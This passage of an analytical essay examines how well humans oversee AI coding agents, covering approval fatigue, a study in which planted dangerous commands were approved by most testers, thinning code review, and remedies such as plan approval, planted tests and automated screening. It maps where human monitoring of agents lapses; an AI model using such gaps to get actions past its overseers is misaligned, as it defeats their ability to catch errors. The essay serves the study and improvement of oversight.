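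The 97% also leaves out people who no longer see requests. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with requests turned off. Those users may be taking a bigger risk than Tom, but they aren't approving out of habit, because they decided once not to be asked.

### A dangerous command among safe ones

Nadia and Tom differ only in what they do with dangerous requests. These are rare, so a researcher has to plant some to tell the two people apart. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

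Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in the session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

That 5% is only slightly higher than the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission requests in general, which is about 3%, and nearly all of those requests are presumably safe. The two figures come from different groups, but they suggest that late in a session testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

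Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could tiredness or boredom. Testers who had seen fifty safe requests also had reason to expect the next one to be safe. Each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have answered more requests before it appeared. A better test would plant several commands per person, at random points over several days. If a night's sleep restored people's attention completely, tiredness would be a better explanation than habit.

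About 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, so repetition during it can explain at most the other 12 points. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "OK", formed over years of cookie notices and software updates. Others may have noticed the command without recognising that it was dangerous. Asking testers afterwards to pick the dangerous command out of a list would have separated these two explanations.

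The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and programmers whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. I expect the rate to be different in ordinary work, but it would have to be several times higher for step-by-step approval to look like a good safeguard.

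Anthropic published the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most requests for approval, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the product, also considers "confirmation fatigue" real. He doesn't think that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will keep them safe.

### Approving less and interrupting more

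A more hopeful possibility is that experienced users stop reading each request because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work that starts with an instruction and ends when the agent stops. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

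The rise in interruptions may only replace the rejections that people no longer make. Suppose a turn contains three permission requests and a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one. She would object at least once in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³ = 0.087), which is as often as an experienced user interrupts.

Not all interruptions are oversight, either. Anthropic found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. The logs don't record whether they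 were watching during those turns.

Anthropic offers other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The program also requires approval by default, so newcomers start by approving each step whether or not they prefer to. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, as the heaviest users of Bing Copilot were.

Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The number of interventions has the same weakness as the approval rate, because it depends on how often people need to step in.

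To find out whether monitoring works, researchers would have to plant faults in the agent's work, in a copy of the project where nothing could be damaged, and compare how often people interrupt faulty and sound turns. Suppose 2% of turns are faulty. Someone who interrupts 60% of the faulty turns and 8% of the sound ones has an overall rate of about 9%, the same as someone who interrupts 9% of turns whether or not they are faulty.

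The timing of the interruption would matter too. A programmer who spots a bad edit after ten minutes can usually undo it, but she can't recall an email the agent has sent to a customer. In a sample of almost a million agent actions from a wider range of products, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. For those actions, monitoring works only if the person steps in before the agent acts.

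Even if monitoring works for programmers, it may not work for the admissions officer. As Anthropic points out, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test it before releasing it. When the university wrongly rejects an applicant, she goes elsewhere, and the officer may never learn of the mistake.

### Twice the output, no rise in reversals

The software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI had reviewers check finished code changes instead of individual commands. According to He and colleagues, output per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That seems to suggest that less careful review did no harm.

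Review certainly became thinner. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over roughly the same period, the total number of changes grew 3.1 times. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
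| A person commented in writing | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold, while the number that people commented on rose by two thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, which is more consistent with the heavier workload than with a loss of attention.

Reviewers also don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. After adjusting for size, changes that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same person in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

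A steady reversal rate is reassuring about sudden disasters, but He and colleagues note that it misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A company often fixes a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, so the fault never counts as a reversal. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, faster than changes in general, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were in old code or new.

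The reversal rate also depends on the oversight it is supposed to measure. Somebody has to find a fault before the company can reverse the change, and people who read less code will find fewer faults. The rate can also stay level while the number of faults grows. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, even as the share of all changes that were reversed fell slightly.

Evidence from public software projects raises a similar difficulty. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor,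 so a few prolific people probably account for it. Review rates were lowest, below 30%, among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". But these contributors seem to have worked with little review even before such tools were in use, since only about half of their changes had received a review in early 2024.

### Which remedies would help

An agent could ask for approval less often, with each request covering more of the work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, so the company lets them approve a whole plan before work begins. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, because the testers saw only a planted command. The obvious next experiment is to plant a dangerous plan.

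Approving a plan also can't catch a mistake the agent makes while carrying it out. People could therefore approve both the plan and, separately, any irreversible action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and an instruction sets off about ten actions, as in Anthropic's data, the agent would ask for permission to take an irreversible action about once every 12 instructions, which is rare enough for the request to stand out.

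Planted tests can reduce habitual approval as well as measure it. At some airports, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Planted errors would give an overseer a reason to keep looking, and the feedback that made people less willing to accept wrong answers from a chatbot. But someone who has seen many tests may dismiss a real danger as another test. Measuring one person's performance also takes a long time. If an overseer had one test a week for a year and caught half of them, the estimate of her detection rate would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

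Rotation means replacing an overseer before her attention fades. If repetition caused the whole fall in detection in the planted-command study, replacing the overseer every few dozen requests would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. Five in six would still go undetected. A newcomer also knows less about the project and may miss problems that her predecessor would have noticed.

Adding a second person has a similar limit. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match when an AI identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% (1 − 0.864² = 0.254). But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since both might miss the same unfamiliar command,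 and each might leave the careful reading to the other.

Automated screening can handle the volume because repetition doesn't make software less accurate. Willison points out that Anthropic's automated check would still have missed 11% of the planted commands, but the testers missed far more, so I think automated screening is the better choice for routine commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

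However, screening leaves people with rare and difficult cases, which they may judge less well if they no longer see the ordinary ones. They may also become complacent about the screening itself. He and colleagues studied a company where automated reviewers came to cover 84% of changes, and they note that the evaluation of such tools has only just begun.

These remedies work best in combination. In the admissions office, software could flag applications with unfamiliar grading scales, and the officer could read those closely, along with a random sample of the rest. Each week, the university could also add a few invented applicants whose AI recommendations contain mistakes. If she caught nine in ten of those mistakes in March but only half in June, the university could lighten her load or change the process before missed mistakes harmed real applicants.
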